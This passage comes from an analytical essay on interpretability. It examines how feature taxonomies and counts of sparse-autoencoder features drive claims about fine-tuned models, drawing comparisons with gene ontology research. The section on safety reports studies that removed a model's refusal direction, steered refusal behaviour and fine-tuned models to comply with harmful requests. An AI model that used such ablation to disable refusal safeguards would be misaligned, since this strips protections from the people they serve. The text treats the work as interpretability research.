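Even if a person read all 205 features from the SimPO study and corrected every label, the percentages would still depend on the categories. Somebody has to decide which categories exist, how broad they are, and what to do with a feature that fits two of them or none. A sample with a hundred times as many features would reduce the sampling error to a tenth, but another set of categories could still give a different answer.

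### Two categories for one idea

Boughorbel and colleagues report that factual verification rose by 88.8 percent and hallucination detection fell by 68.5 percent, but they define the two categories in nearly the same way. Factual verification means checking whether claims match the information provided, and hallucination detection means recognising fabrications and factual errors in the model's output. A feature that is active when a summary contains an invented claim fits both definitions. Together, the two categories went from 6 of 112 features to 4 of 89, a 16 percent fall in their combined share.

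The two categories are also in different classes, with factual verification under information processing and hallucination detection under error handling. This table shows both classes recalculated with the two categories kept together.

| Placement | Information processing | Error handling |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 19 → 16 (+6.0%) | 7 → 4 (−28.1%) |
| Both in information processing | 23 → 17 (−7.0%) | 3 → 3 (+25.8%) |
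| Both in error handling | 17 → 13 (−3.8%) | 9 → 7 (−2.1%) |

The count of error-handling features fell by 28 percent, hardly changed or rose by 26 percent, depending on which of three defensible ways a researcher chooses to categorise a handful of features.

The largest gain in the study also depends on how the categories are drawn. Instruction following and template following each rose by 151.7 percent, but instruction following belongs to a class that fell by 13.5 percent, and template following to one that rose by 4.9 percent. The definition of instruction following includes detecting formatting requirements, which makes it hard to separate from a third category, structured output generation, which fell from eight features to four. Merging instruction following with structured output generation would reduce the 151.7 percent gain to 0.7 percent.

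Even the safety result depends on one such decision. The self-reference category includes disclosures about being an AI and about the model's limitations. Someone who considers such honesty a safety matter would move the category's features (nine in the instruction-tuned model, four in the SimPO model) into the safety class, and the gain in safety would then be 7 percent instead of 32.8 percent. Many other regroupings would change the figures less, but a reader who sees only one taxonomy can't tell which results depend on it.

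### Who draws up the categories

Boughorbel and colleagues describe their categories in the appendix as the "taxonomy acquired for SimPO latents". Taken literally, this means that Claude built the categories from the SimPO model's features and then applied them to the instruction-tuned model's features too. The main text is less clear and could mean that Claude built them from both models' features.

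A taxonomy built from one model's features favours that model. Every category starts with at least one SimPO feature, so a topic found only in the instruction-tuned model gets no category, and its complete loss cannot appear in the table. A topic that happens to have several SimPO features is also more likely to get its own category, which will tend to show a gain. The counts show no obvious sign of this, since Claude assigned all but one of the instruction-tuned model's 112 features to a category, but it may have put features that fitted poorly into the nearest one.

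Another run of the same procedure might also produce different categories, though the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B generated about 18 categories of reasoning in each of five runs, and most of the themes appeared in at least four. However, two taxonomies can cover the same themes and still separate "fact-checking" from "error handling" differently, which is enough to change the SimPO percentages. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of software engineering, found more consistent results with a method that groups texts by numerical similarity and relies less on the language model.

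The names of the categories affect the result, as do their definitions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reassigned the definitions in three sets of rules for coding political texts, and language models rarely followed the new ones. If a researcher defines "safety" narrowly, a language model may therefore still include every feature that sounds like safety in the everyday sense. People also have trouble with such rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which treats the written rules as part of the measuring instrument, cites a case in which independent coders had an agreement score of only about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

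### How fine the categories are

Geneticists have measured how much the breadth of a category matters. *Pathway size matters* (Karp, Midford and colleagues, 2021) compared two databases that sort the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* into pathways, which are groups of genes that work on related chemical reactions. KEGG has one pathway of 78 genes for purine metabolism, while EcoCyc divides purine metabolism into smaller pathways, including one of 10 genes.

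Suppose two of those 10 genes are significantly more active in an experiment. After correction for multiple testing, the p-value is 0.027 for the EcoCyc pathway and 0.25 for the KEGG one, so only a researcher who uses EcoCyc would report a finding. In Karp and colleagues' examples, the choice of pathway definitions changed p-values by up to nine orders of magnitude, whereas statistical corrections typically changed them by about two. Researchers put a lot of care into the corrections but, according to the paper, seem unaware of the larger effect of pathway definitions.

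Broad categories are also hard to interpret. One KEGG pathway for three amino acids contains 21 separate processes, and readers cannot tell from a high score which of them changed. Similarly, the SimPO class for user interaction shrank overall, but within it the number of instruction-following features doubled while the number of query-classification features fell from ten to five.

Narrower categories aren't always better, because each one contains fewer features and chance affects it more. Karp and colleagues prefer EcoCyc because most of its pathways correspond to a single process, which the cell often regulates as a unit. Feature categories have no comparable standard. For example, nobody has shown that the features under "instruction following" work together in the model.

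### Features that fit no category

Most features in a large dictionary have nothing to do with being an assistant. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra drew up the seven categories, including "collateral", after reading descriptions of the features that fine-tuning had disrupted. Chopra told GPT-5.4-mini that the features came from a study of fine-tuning, asked it which goal of fine-tuning best explained each one, and told it to use "collateral" by default for anything unrelated to an assistant's abilities.

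Chopra concludes that fine-tuning is not fully "surgical" because so many disrupted features were "collateral" and because code features changed in tasks without any programming. But the name "collateral" already implies damage. If the category were called "other", the result would be that some of the changed features were about other things, as one would expect from a dictionary trained on general text.

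Chopra classified only the disrupted features, so the background rate is missing here too. With the largest dictionary, 6 of the 50 features that tool-calling training disrupted at layer 22 were collateral. If 60 percent of all features were collateral by the same rules, a random disturbance would affect about 30 collateral features out of 50, and a result of 6 would mean that fine-tuning had disrupted far fewer of them than expected by chance. If only 5 percent of the dictionary were collateral, 6 or more would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, and the result would support Chopra's conclusion.

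The default also does not depend on what each model was trained to do. School mathematics problems are often about buying fruit, so a feature for apples might change because it is useful for the task and still count as collateral damage.

The SimPO taxonomy has the opposite problem, since none of its 30 categories is for leftovers, and 200 of the 205 features ended up in one of them. Kim and colleagues estimated that nearly half the features in an ordinary dictionary for Gemma-2-9b have no coherent pattern. The model-specific features may be clearer, but if even a tenth of them fitted nowhere, about 20 would be scattered among the named categories, and most of the published changes are differences of only one to five features.

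Adding an "other" category helps only if the language model uses it properly. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), GPT and Grok models put far too many Bengali social media posts into "Other", although people had sorted the posts into topics such as technology and education. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) found that language models sorting German survey answers used the leftover category less than human coders did. People also disagree about when to use it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, which compares features with brain scans, "other" had the lowest agreement of the five types, with a kappa of 0.58 against 0.74 to 0.83 for the rest.

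### Features that fit several categories

The overlap between factual verification and hallucination detection would matter less if a feature could count in both. The Gene Ontology, the most widely used system for describing what genes do, has more than 40,000 terms, arranged from general to specific, and lets a gene have any number of them. However, counting an item in several categories introduces another bias.

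*Annotation Enrichment Analysis* (Glass and Girvan, 2012) demonstrated the bias with random data. Human genes have an average of 43 terms for biological processes. The researchers created 200 random sets of 200 genes, chosen so that the sets' averages ranged from 21 to 65 terms per gene. They used Fisher's exact test, the standard over-representation test, to look for terms that were unusually common in each set. Sets with more terms per gene looked more enriched, even though the sets had no shared function.

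They next replaced the real categories with meaningless ones, each made by combining random terms until it covered about as many genes as a real category. When they tested 309 published gene lists, mostly from research on cancer and stem cells, Fisher's test gave almost as many significant matches with the fake categories as with the real ones. The test assumes that every gene is equally likely to belong to a category, but well-studied genes belong to many more categories than others and appear more often in published lists. All but four of the 309 lists had more terms per gene than average.

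Glass and Girvan propose counting the links between genes and terms, rather than the genes themselves, and comparing the count with random reshuffles in which each gene and each term keeps its number of links. With this method, they found fewer matches with real categories and none with fake ones.

The same bias could affect features. Suppose a language model sorts features into ten categories and can put a feature in more than one. It assigns model A's features to 1.2 categories on average and model B's to 1.8, perhaps because B's labels are vaguer. If the assignments are spread evenly, each category contains 12 percent of A's features and 18 percent of B's, so B would seem to have gained 50 percent in every category. A simple fix is to give each feature a total weight of one, so that a feature in two categories adds half to each.

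*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* tested a similar approach, in which GPT-4 gave a confidence for each category instead of choosing one. The ranking of the categories by how well they predicted brain activity stayed the same. The study also shows that a category's share of the features can depend on an arbitrary threshold. It defines "prediction" features as those with a correlation above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut their share from 24 to 11 percent. The main result, that meaning-related features predict brain activity best, hardly changed, because it depends on the features' activations rather than their number.

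### When the categories change

The Gene Ontology's curators revise it constantly, so geneticists can check whether old conclusions still hold under new categories. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed gene lists from 104 analyses of diseases, using versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015. They scored how similar the significant terms from each version were to those from a 2015 version, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). When they changed only which genes were assigned to which terms, the median similarity was at most 0.1 for every year up to 2010.

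For example, biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the influenza virus by producing interferon-gamma. The ontology had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until 2008, and until 2011 the term covered only 15 genes, two of which were among the 967 in the influenza list. By 2012 it covered 87 genes, and the term became significant even though the patient data had not changed. Tomczak and colleagues suggest that the 2009 pandemic had drawn more research to the subject.

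Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, are more optimistic. They reran more than 2,500 published gene lists and found that 53 percent of the results were stable, rising to 71 percent among those less than ten years old. They called a result stable if its old and new terms were more alike than those of 95 percent of unrelated pairs of lists. This standard is lenient, since an overlap of 0.01 could be enough to pass. Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues (2025), in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, add that one earlier study found results surprisingly stable if closely related terms count as a match. The broad theme of a result may therefore stay the same even when a revision changes most of its individual terms.

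Sorting features into categories is less reliable than sorting genes. Pitarch and colleagues point out that a gene's sequence is stable and easy to define, while its function is neither. Because the sequence stays the same when beliefs about function change, a researcher can take a gene list from 2004 and sort it again with today's categories. Features are less stable, since another training run may split or merge them. Geneticists also share one ontology, keep its old versions, and base its categories partly on laboratory experiments. Most feature studies invent their own categories and use a language model's reading of some excerpts as evidence.

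### Reducing the dependence on categories

The simplest safeguard is to fix the categories before looking at the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu derived five subcategories of meaning from three earlier neuroscience research programmes, predicted which brain regions each would match, and only then examined the features. They also repeated the analysis with two alternative schemes. However, fixed categories can miss a change nobody expected.

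A compromise is to build the categories from both models' combined features. A researcher could mix the 113 and 92 features in one list, remove any sign of which model each came from, and have the language model draw up the categories and sort the features before anyone looks at the totals. The labelling prompt that Boughorbel and colleagues print already leaves out the model's name and, unlike Chopra's prompt, doesn't mention the purpose of the study.

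Fixing the categories makes repeated analyses agree. However, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer feedback, warns that a repeatable result can repeat the same error, and that rebuilding the taxonomy could make the results unstable again. Reporting results under several taxonomies is therefore better. *From Images to Tasks* (2026), which sorts the things people ask chatbots to do with images, built its taxonomy six times, three with a limit of 10 categories and three with a limit of 20. Doing the same for the SimPO features would take a few hours at most. A change that has the same sign under all six taxonomies would be more convincing than a single figure of 32.8 percent.

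### Categories drawn from the data

Researchers can also let the model's activations determine the categories. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features on activations from models that reason step by step. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the reasoning, so each feature represents a type of sentence, such as one that checks an earlier result. These features are the categories, and a language model only names them.

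The researchers scored every candidate taxonomy on whether a language model can identify from the description which sentences belong to a category, how confidently it can place sentences, and how distinct the categories are. Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20. When they trained one dictionary of 15 features with five different seeds, 93 percent of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30 percent for large dictionaries. For that model, 14 of the 15 names also agreed with names people had written.

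This approach is much less arbitrary because the categories come from the model and are almost the same in every run. But the researchers still chose the range of sizes and the scoring rules, and the taxonomy classifies sentences rather than features. A researcher could sort the features of a large dictionary in a similar way by grouping those that tend to be active together and naming the groups afterwards.

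Geneticists have built an ontology, called NeXO, that derives its categories from networks of interacting proteins. Many of these categories match Gene Ontology terms, and independent experiments support some of the new ones. But Pitarch and colleagues doubt that such ontologies will be widely used, because the categories often lack informative names. Feature studies would face the same trade-off if they grouped features by their activations. Those groups might be more reliable than categories such as "safety" or "code", but they might not correspond to anything a reader wants to know about a model.

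## Whether more features mean more capability or more safety

If model A has 10 safety features and model B has 20, and the difference has passed every check so far, model B is still not necessarily safer. A feature can be about safety in several ways, and some of them have little to do with how a model behaves.

### Four things a safety feature can show

| What the feature may show | Safety example | Coding example | How to check |
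|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a topic | A feature is active on requests to pick locks | A feature is active on Python code | Read new texts that do and do not activate it |
| The model represents the topic in a separate direction | Lock picking has a different direction from harm in general | Missing brackets have a different direction from Python in general | Compare directions across several dictionaries |
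| The model uses the feature to compute its output | Removing the direction changes the answer about locks | Removing the direction changes the code | Ablation and steering |
| The model behaves well | It turns away a burglar and helps someone who is locked out | Its programs pass their tests | Behavioural tests |

Labels describe only what activates a feature, so the labelling pipeline mainly tests whether the model recognises a concept. It does not test whether the model uses the concept or how the model behaves. A feature count is also weak evidence that the model distinguishes several concepts, because feature splitting can give one concept several directions.

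A model can represent a prompt as harmful and still give a harmful answer. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though its activations were already on the "danger" side at layer 20.

Models also have separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) steered models along each direction while asking them whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues interpret the second result as an unchanged judgement, but it is less convincing than the first because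 steering towards refusal would also promote words like "No".

A concept that a model represents well may still not affect a particular decision. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Copying more of the directions for moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at what a single direction for harm could account for. Extra features for moral distinctions would therefore probably not affect refusals in this model. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals did depend on broader moral content.

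### Ten features and no refusals

A model could have ten features for harmful requests, one each for weapons, drugs, fraud and so on, and still comply with every harmful request. Another could have a single feature for harmful requests of any kind and refuse them all. Counting features would wrongly make the first model look much safer.

Model A would be easy to build from a chat model that already has the ten features. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, its refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25 percent to zero. A probe could still identify moral content with 100 percent accuracy, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal judgement of harm. A count of features for recognising harm could therefore stay the same after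 a change that makes a model comply with everything.

Real models also have something like model B's single control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions that lack information and tasks the model cannot do. The team, which included Boughorbel, Durrani and Hawasly from the earlier SimPO study, extracted these directions from three models. One was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b at layer 20, the same model and layer as in the SimPO study.

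The 11 directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and at least 93 percent of harmless ones for every direction. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it included a legal disclaimer or a statement that the model is not human.

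Joad and colleagues then looked for the features behind these directions. A small group of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger group was specific to one or a few kinds. Some of the more specific features corresponded to particular styles, such as a terse "I don't understand". A model could therefore gain refusal features by learning new ways to phrase a refusal, without refusing anything it used to answer.

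Not all the evidence supports a single control. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), which also studied Gemma-2-9b, reports that removing the features aligned with one category of refusal selectively reduced refusals in that category. Joad and colleagues themselves found that removing the direction for any one kind of request stopped at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction built from all 11 kinds stopped 81 percent. Features for separate kinds of harm may therefore affect whether a model refuses, but showing that they do requires an intervention, such as removing them.

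More detailed features could also make a model safer in one respect and more dangerous in another, and the same ten features could affect safety differently in different models. A model that distinguishes burglary from being locked out can refuse to help a burglar while still helping a homeowner, whereas model B might refuse both. But if a model complies with harmful requests, finer distinctions between explosives or poisons could make its answers more useful to an attacker.

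### The argument from representational room

The best case for counting features does not assume that each feature adds a fixed amount of ability. It treats the count as a sign of what the model has invested in:

1. Training gives more room in the activations to whatever matters for the task.
2. A dictionary gives more features to whatever is frequent and varied in the activations.
3. A category with more features is therefore one in which the model has invested more.
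4. More investment usually means more ability.

Research on image recognition provides some evidence for this. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the individual units of image networks with 1,197 visual concepts that people had marked in pictures. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the area where it was most active overlapped enough with the marked area. They summarised each layer by counting the distinct concepts that had a detector, much as later studies count labelled features.

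The counts partly reflected what each network's task required. Networks trained to recognise places, which usually contain many objects, had more detectors than networks trained to recognise single objects. A network that learned to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input. The number of object detectors also correlated with accuracy on a new task, recognising human actions. However, networks trained with human labels clustered apart from those trained without them, and this gap may explain much of the correlation. The most accurate network also had fewer object detectors than a network of the same design trained on places.

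Step 1 fails when something important is also hard to compute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 percent. More units also responded to the easy property. Properties that are common in the training data or that a network learns early also take up more of the representation. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed.

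If harmful requests are easy to spot from a few words, they could take up much of a model's representation even if the model handles them badly. That share is still relevant to behaviour. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that biases in how much of the representation each feature occupies affect which properties a model uses when it learns a further task.

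Step 2 is roughly true, but it makes the count depend on the dictionary's training text as well as on the model. A feature reduces reconstruction error in proportion to how often its concept appears in that text and to the square of the concept's strength. If lock picking has strength 3 and appears on 10 tokens in a million, a feature for it reduces error by at most 10 × 3², or 90 units per million tokens. If the text included many locksmiths' forums, lock picking might appear on 1,000 tokens in a million, and the reduction could be up to 9,000. Training would then favour giving lock picking several features, even though the model's own representation of it was the same. This is probably why adding safety text to the dictionary's training text produced more "safety features" for an unchanged Llama.

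Using the same text for both models reduces this problem, but the text still determines which changes can show up in the feature counts. If the text contains few programs, a model that has become much better at programming may gain few code features.

The inference in step 3 is also weak because a dictionary can contain well-labelled features without having learned what the model uses its capacity for. Some of the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues tested even reconstructed the activations as well as fully trained ones.

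Step 4 does not account for efficiency. A model that memorised the answers to a hundred multiplication problems might need a hundred features, while one that learned a general method might need ten and also solve problems outside that hundred. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features that were active on nearly all examples of a task and found between 4 and 78, depending on the task and the type of dictionary. It measured what the features contributed by removing them and checking the model's performance, and did not treat a larger set as a better account of the task.

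### The same ability with 80 percent fewer detectors

Bau and colleagues also showed that a count can collapse while ability stays exactly the same. They took the 256 units of one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and applied a random rotation Q. If f(x) is the layer's output for picture x, the rotated layer outputs Qf(x), so each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation before doing its usual work:

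g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so the network's answer for each picture stays the same. But the rotated layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer concepts. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability and the ability to tell pictures apart are different qualities, and that researchers have to measure them separately.

This exact result does not carry over to sparse dictionaries, because they look for directions and not for individual units. If somebody rotates all the activations, the dictionary's encoder, directions and offset can rotate with them:

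ReLU(W_enc Qᵀ (Qx − Qb) + b_enc) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc) = z

Every feature's activation and the reconstruction error are the same as before, because rotation does not change distances. Training might produce a slightly different result, since common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately, but there is no reason to expect an 80 percent drop.

Stretching or shrinking a direction, however, can change which features a dictionary learns. Suppose a layer shrinks its lock-picking direction to a tenth of its former size and the next layer multiplies it by ten. The output stays the same, but the concept's strength falls from 3 to 0.3, so a feature for it reduces error by 0.09 units per token instead of 9. A dictionary with limited space would probably use the slot for another feature. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, rescale their activations before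 each layer, so the next layer cannot always undo such a change exactly. But training can produce large differences in variance on its own, as it did with the easy and hard properties.

Refusal may be an example of this. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among the 10% of directions with the least variance. When a dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations, representing such a direction in detail reduces the error only slightly, even though removing the direction stopped the model from refusing.

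Bau and colleagues also found two cases, neither involving rotation, in which the number of detectors and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. In another network, tripling the number of units in the last layer from 256 to 768 produced many more detectors, but accuracy was half a percentage point lower than in the standard network. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, because networks that differed only in their random starting point had similar numbers of detectors.

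### One feature for using tools

Tool use is another example of a large behaviour change that depends on very few features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call software tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with features reserved for each model, and looked for features that were much more active on tool-use text than on general text.

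They then amplified selected features in the trained model and tested it on 40 prompts. The table gives the change in the share of correct tool calls at layer 13, using the best amplification strength for each set of features.

| Features amplified | Number of features | Change in correct calls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the trained model | 1 | +65.0 points | 47.9 to 82.1 |
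| Reserved for the trained model | 7 | +47.5 points | 29.8 to 65.2 |
| Shared by both models | 38 | +62.5 points | 43.8 to 81.2 |
| Reserved and shared together | 9 | +35.0 points | 17.9 to 52.1 |
| From a crosscoder without reserved features | 2 | +57.5 points | 41.5 to 73.5 |
| From a crosscoder without reserved features | 33 | +70.0 points | 53.5 to 86.5 |
| Reserved for the base model | any | 0 | 0 to 0 |

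One feature from one crosscoder had about the same effect as 33 from another. If the count measured the ability, the same model would appear to have 33 times as much of it when analysed with the second crosscoder. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since two features from the second crosscoder already added 57.5 points. But larger sets did not reliably have larger effects, and amplifying all seven reserved tool-use features did less than amplifying the best one. The pattern extended beyond layer 13, with a single feature adding at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested.

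The last row had to be zero because features reserved for the base model have no direction in the trained model, so it is not a strong control. Shportko and colleagues say they included it to check their code. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would have been a more informative control. The +65.0-point result may be too high, because it is the best of many combinations and the researchers did not repeat it with new prompts.

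It is also doubtful that the feature represents an ability. It responds to the markers that surround a tool call, and its label describes the structure of a dialogue with tools. The evaluation counted a call as correct if the tool's name matched one listed in the prompt, even if the tool was wrong for the task. In the published example, the steered model made up a user's question about splitting a list, called a tool to answer it, and received the full score.

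Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measured propensity, and that they did not try to get the base model to use tools through better prompting. They also found that passing the trained model's activations through a crosscoder, without amplifying any features, raised correct calls from 19 percent to an average of 50 percent, with gains ranging from 7 to 64 points depending on the crosscoder. The model's weights did not change, so the scores probably reflect how readily it makes a call more than what it is able to do.

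### Feature shares beside a test of five skills

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct comparison by measuring both features and behaviour for the same five reasoning skills. The skills were calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval and "diagnostic" (finding and correcting errors). The benchmark covers these skills in mathematics, science, coding and general tasks, with 50 to 200 questions for each combination of skill and domain.

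The researchers compared Qwen3 base models with versions fine-tuned on mathematics in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. One language model then labelled the features, and another scored how strongly each label related to each skill. A feature counted towards a skill if its label scored at least 0.5.

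The two training methods produced different results on the behavioural test. On mathematics, the supervised 4-billion-parameter model's diagnostic score rose to about three times the base model's, while enumeration and simulation fell below the base model's level. Reinforcement learning produced a more even profile.

Judging by the feature shares alone, the two training methods had similar effects. At layer 16, the shares for fact retrieval and diagnostic rose after both, those for calculation and simulation stayed about the same, and enumeration remained rare. Diagnostic also rose on the test after supervised fine-tuning, but the test showed a fall in simulation that the feature shares did not. Bai and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between the shares and the scores, and they describe their autoencoders as informative but not definitive.

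Shared vocabulary may also partly explain the agreement on the diagnostic skill. The scoring instructions for that skill list phrases such as "wait" and "let's recheck" as indicators, so a feature for the word "wait" could count as diagnostic. The behavioural test required an explicit self-check as well as the right answer. A model that learned these phrases from its teacher could therefore do better on both measures without finding more errors.

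A second comparison of the two training methods points against the count more strongly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained both versions of each model on identical data and compared them with the base model using crosscoders. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning produced few. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

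| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning (many new features) | Reinforcement learning (few new features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

The version with fewer new features did better on all three tests, and the version with many new features got worse at science. The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, so many of the "new" features may not be new. But the penalty was the same for both methods, and a researcher who relied on the count would have picked the version that scored lower.

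Shi and colleagues also identified small sets of features that seemed to control the improvement outside mathematics, 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the models trained with reinforcement learning fail 14 to 46 percent of the questions that they had answered correctly but the base model had not. This selection of questions exaggerates the effect, because the models started with every answer right and could not improve. Still, the result is further evidence that the identity of the changed features matters, not their number.

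### What validation would take

A feature count could still predict capability even if individual features do little, just as doctors use many indicators of disease that do not cause it. To establish this, researchers would need a set of models whose behaviour is known to have changed by different amounts. They would then have to show that counts predict the changes in models they had not used to develop the method.

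The number of models matters more than the number of features. To detect a correlation r at the 5 percent level with 80 percent reliability, a study needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

models, where artanh is a standard transformation of the correlation. This gives 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Noise in the counts raises these numbers. If half the variation in a count comes from the seed and the labelling, a true correlation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.5.

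A convincing test could proceed as follows:

1. Train several models in ways that should raise, lower or preserve particular abilities, and save checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way. Include cases designed to mislead the count, such as a model without its refusal direction, or one that has only learned a new style.
2. Measure capability with the best available prompting, and propensity with ordinary prompts. For safety, test both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.
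3. Fix the dictionary settings, labels, categories and formula before looking at the behavioural results.
4. Use some of the training runs to work out how counts relate to behaviour, then predict the results for the others. Whole runs should be held back, since neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model.
5. Compare the predictions with those from simpler measures, such as the overall size of the change in activations or a probe for the category.

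Longer training could increase both the number of new features and the test scores. A count that only reflected the length of training would then seem to predict ability, and Step 5 guards against this error.

No published study appears to have run such a test, although much of the material needed for one exists. Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders at five checkpoints for each training method, but used them to track which features persisted, not to predict scores. Bai and colleagues measured all five skills at successive checkpoints of a smaller model, but analysed features only in the larger one. Five checkpoints from one run would be too few anyway, since a correlation across five points must exceed 0.88 to be significant, even if the points are independent. The SimPO study has only two such comparisons, and its LMArena scores match the feature counts poorly.

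## Other ways to add up feature differences

A feature count gives a feature that controls refusals the same weight as one that responds to a rare surname. It is the simplest case of a weighted sum over the features i in a category c:

S_c = Σ w_i

A count gives every feature a weight w_i of 1. Researchers have also weighted features by how much their activations changed or how strongly they affect the output. Others compare categories with random sets of features, or count responses instead of features. Each of these measures requires fewer of the seven premises than a count does, or weaker versions of them.

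### Weighting by activation

If both models run through the same dictionary on the same text, a natural weight is the change in a feature's average activation times the length of its direction:

S_c = Σ (z̄_i^B − z̄_i^A) ‖d_i‖

Here z̄_i is the mean of z_i over all tokens. The length matters because a dictionary could halve a direction's length and double the feature's activation without changing the reconstruction. In a crosscoder, where only the lengths differ between the models, the weight becomes z̄_i (‖d_i^B‖ − ‖d_i^A‖).

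This sum is much less sensitive than a count to the faults of L1 crosscoders. In the earlier lock-picking example of shrinkage, a count would include a new feature, whereas the weighted sum would show a difference of 2.0 on each token where the feature is active, close to the true 2.1. A decoupled pair (one "chat-only" and one "base-only" feature for the same concept) adds equal positive and negative amounts, which cancel if both features are in the same category. The sum also has no cutoff that a feature could fall just above or below.

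Splitting often leaves the sum of activations unchanged too. If a lock feature has activation 3 on 400 tokens, its activations total 1,200. If it splits into four narrower features, each with activation 3 on 100 of those tokens, their combined total is also 1,200. But a feature that combines two concepts, such as "blue square", lowers the sum, and absorption can move part of the sum to another category.

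A count of changed features ignores how much each one changed, and the amounts can differ widely. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* reports that after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 817 worked mathematics problems, the 100 features that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change in activations. The dictionary had 28,672 features, so the average feature in the top 100 changed about 95 times as much as the average feature outside it.

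The study's main purpose is to predict, before any fine-tuning, which other subjects the training will affect. It does this in two steps:

1. Put worked solutions from the training data into the prompt, and find the set D of 100 features whose activations change most. For the mathematics data, 57 of these 100 were also among the 100 that changed most after real fine-tuning.
2. For each subject in MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, measure how much worked examples from that subject change the same features:

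score = average over questions of Σ (z_i with examples − z_i without)², summed over D

The score's correlation with the size of the change in test results was above 0.7 for three models trained on mathematics and for Qwen trained on code or health dialogues. An advantage of the score over a count is that it needs no labels or categories, because the test questions define each subject.

However, the score predicts only the size of a change, not its direction. Most MMLU-Pro results fell after the mathematics training. Even the mathematics results fell for Qwen (by 2.9 percent) and Llama (by 0.9 percent), and rose only for Gemma (by 1.4 percent). A large change in mathematics features would therefore have been a poor reason to expect better mathematics results. The correlations for mathematics training may also be too high, because the researchers evaluated only the subjects with the largest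 and smallest changes. Predictions were clearly worse with a dictionary of 16,000 features than with one of 131,000. For reinforcement learning, the score worked only when the researchers took the set D from the trained model.

### Weighting by effect

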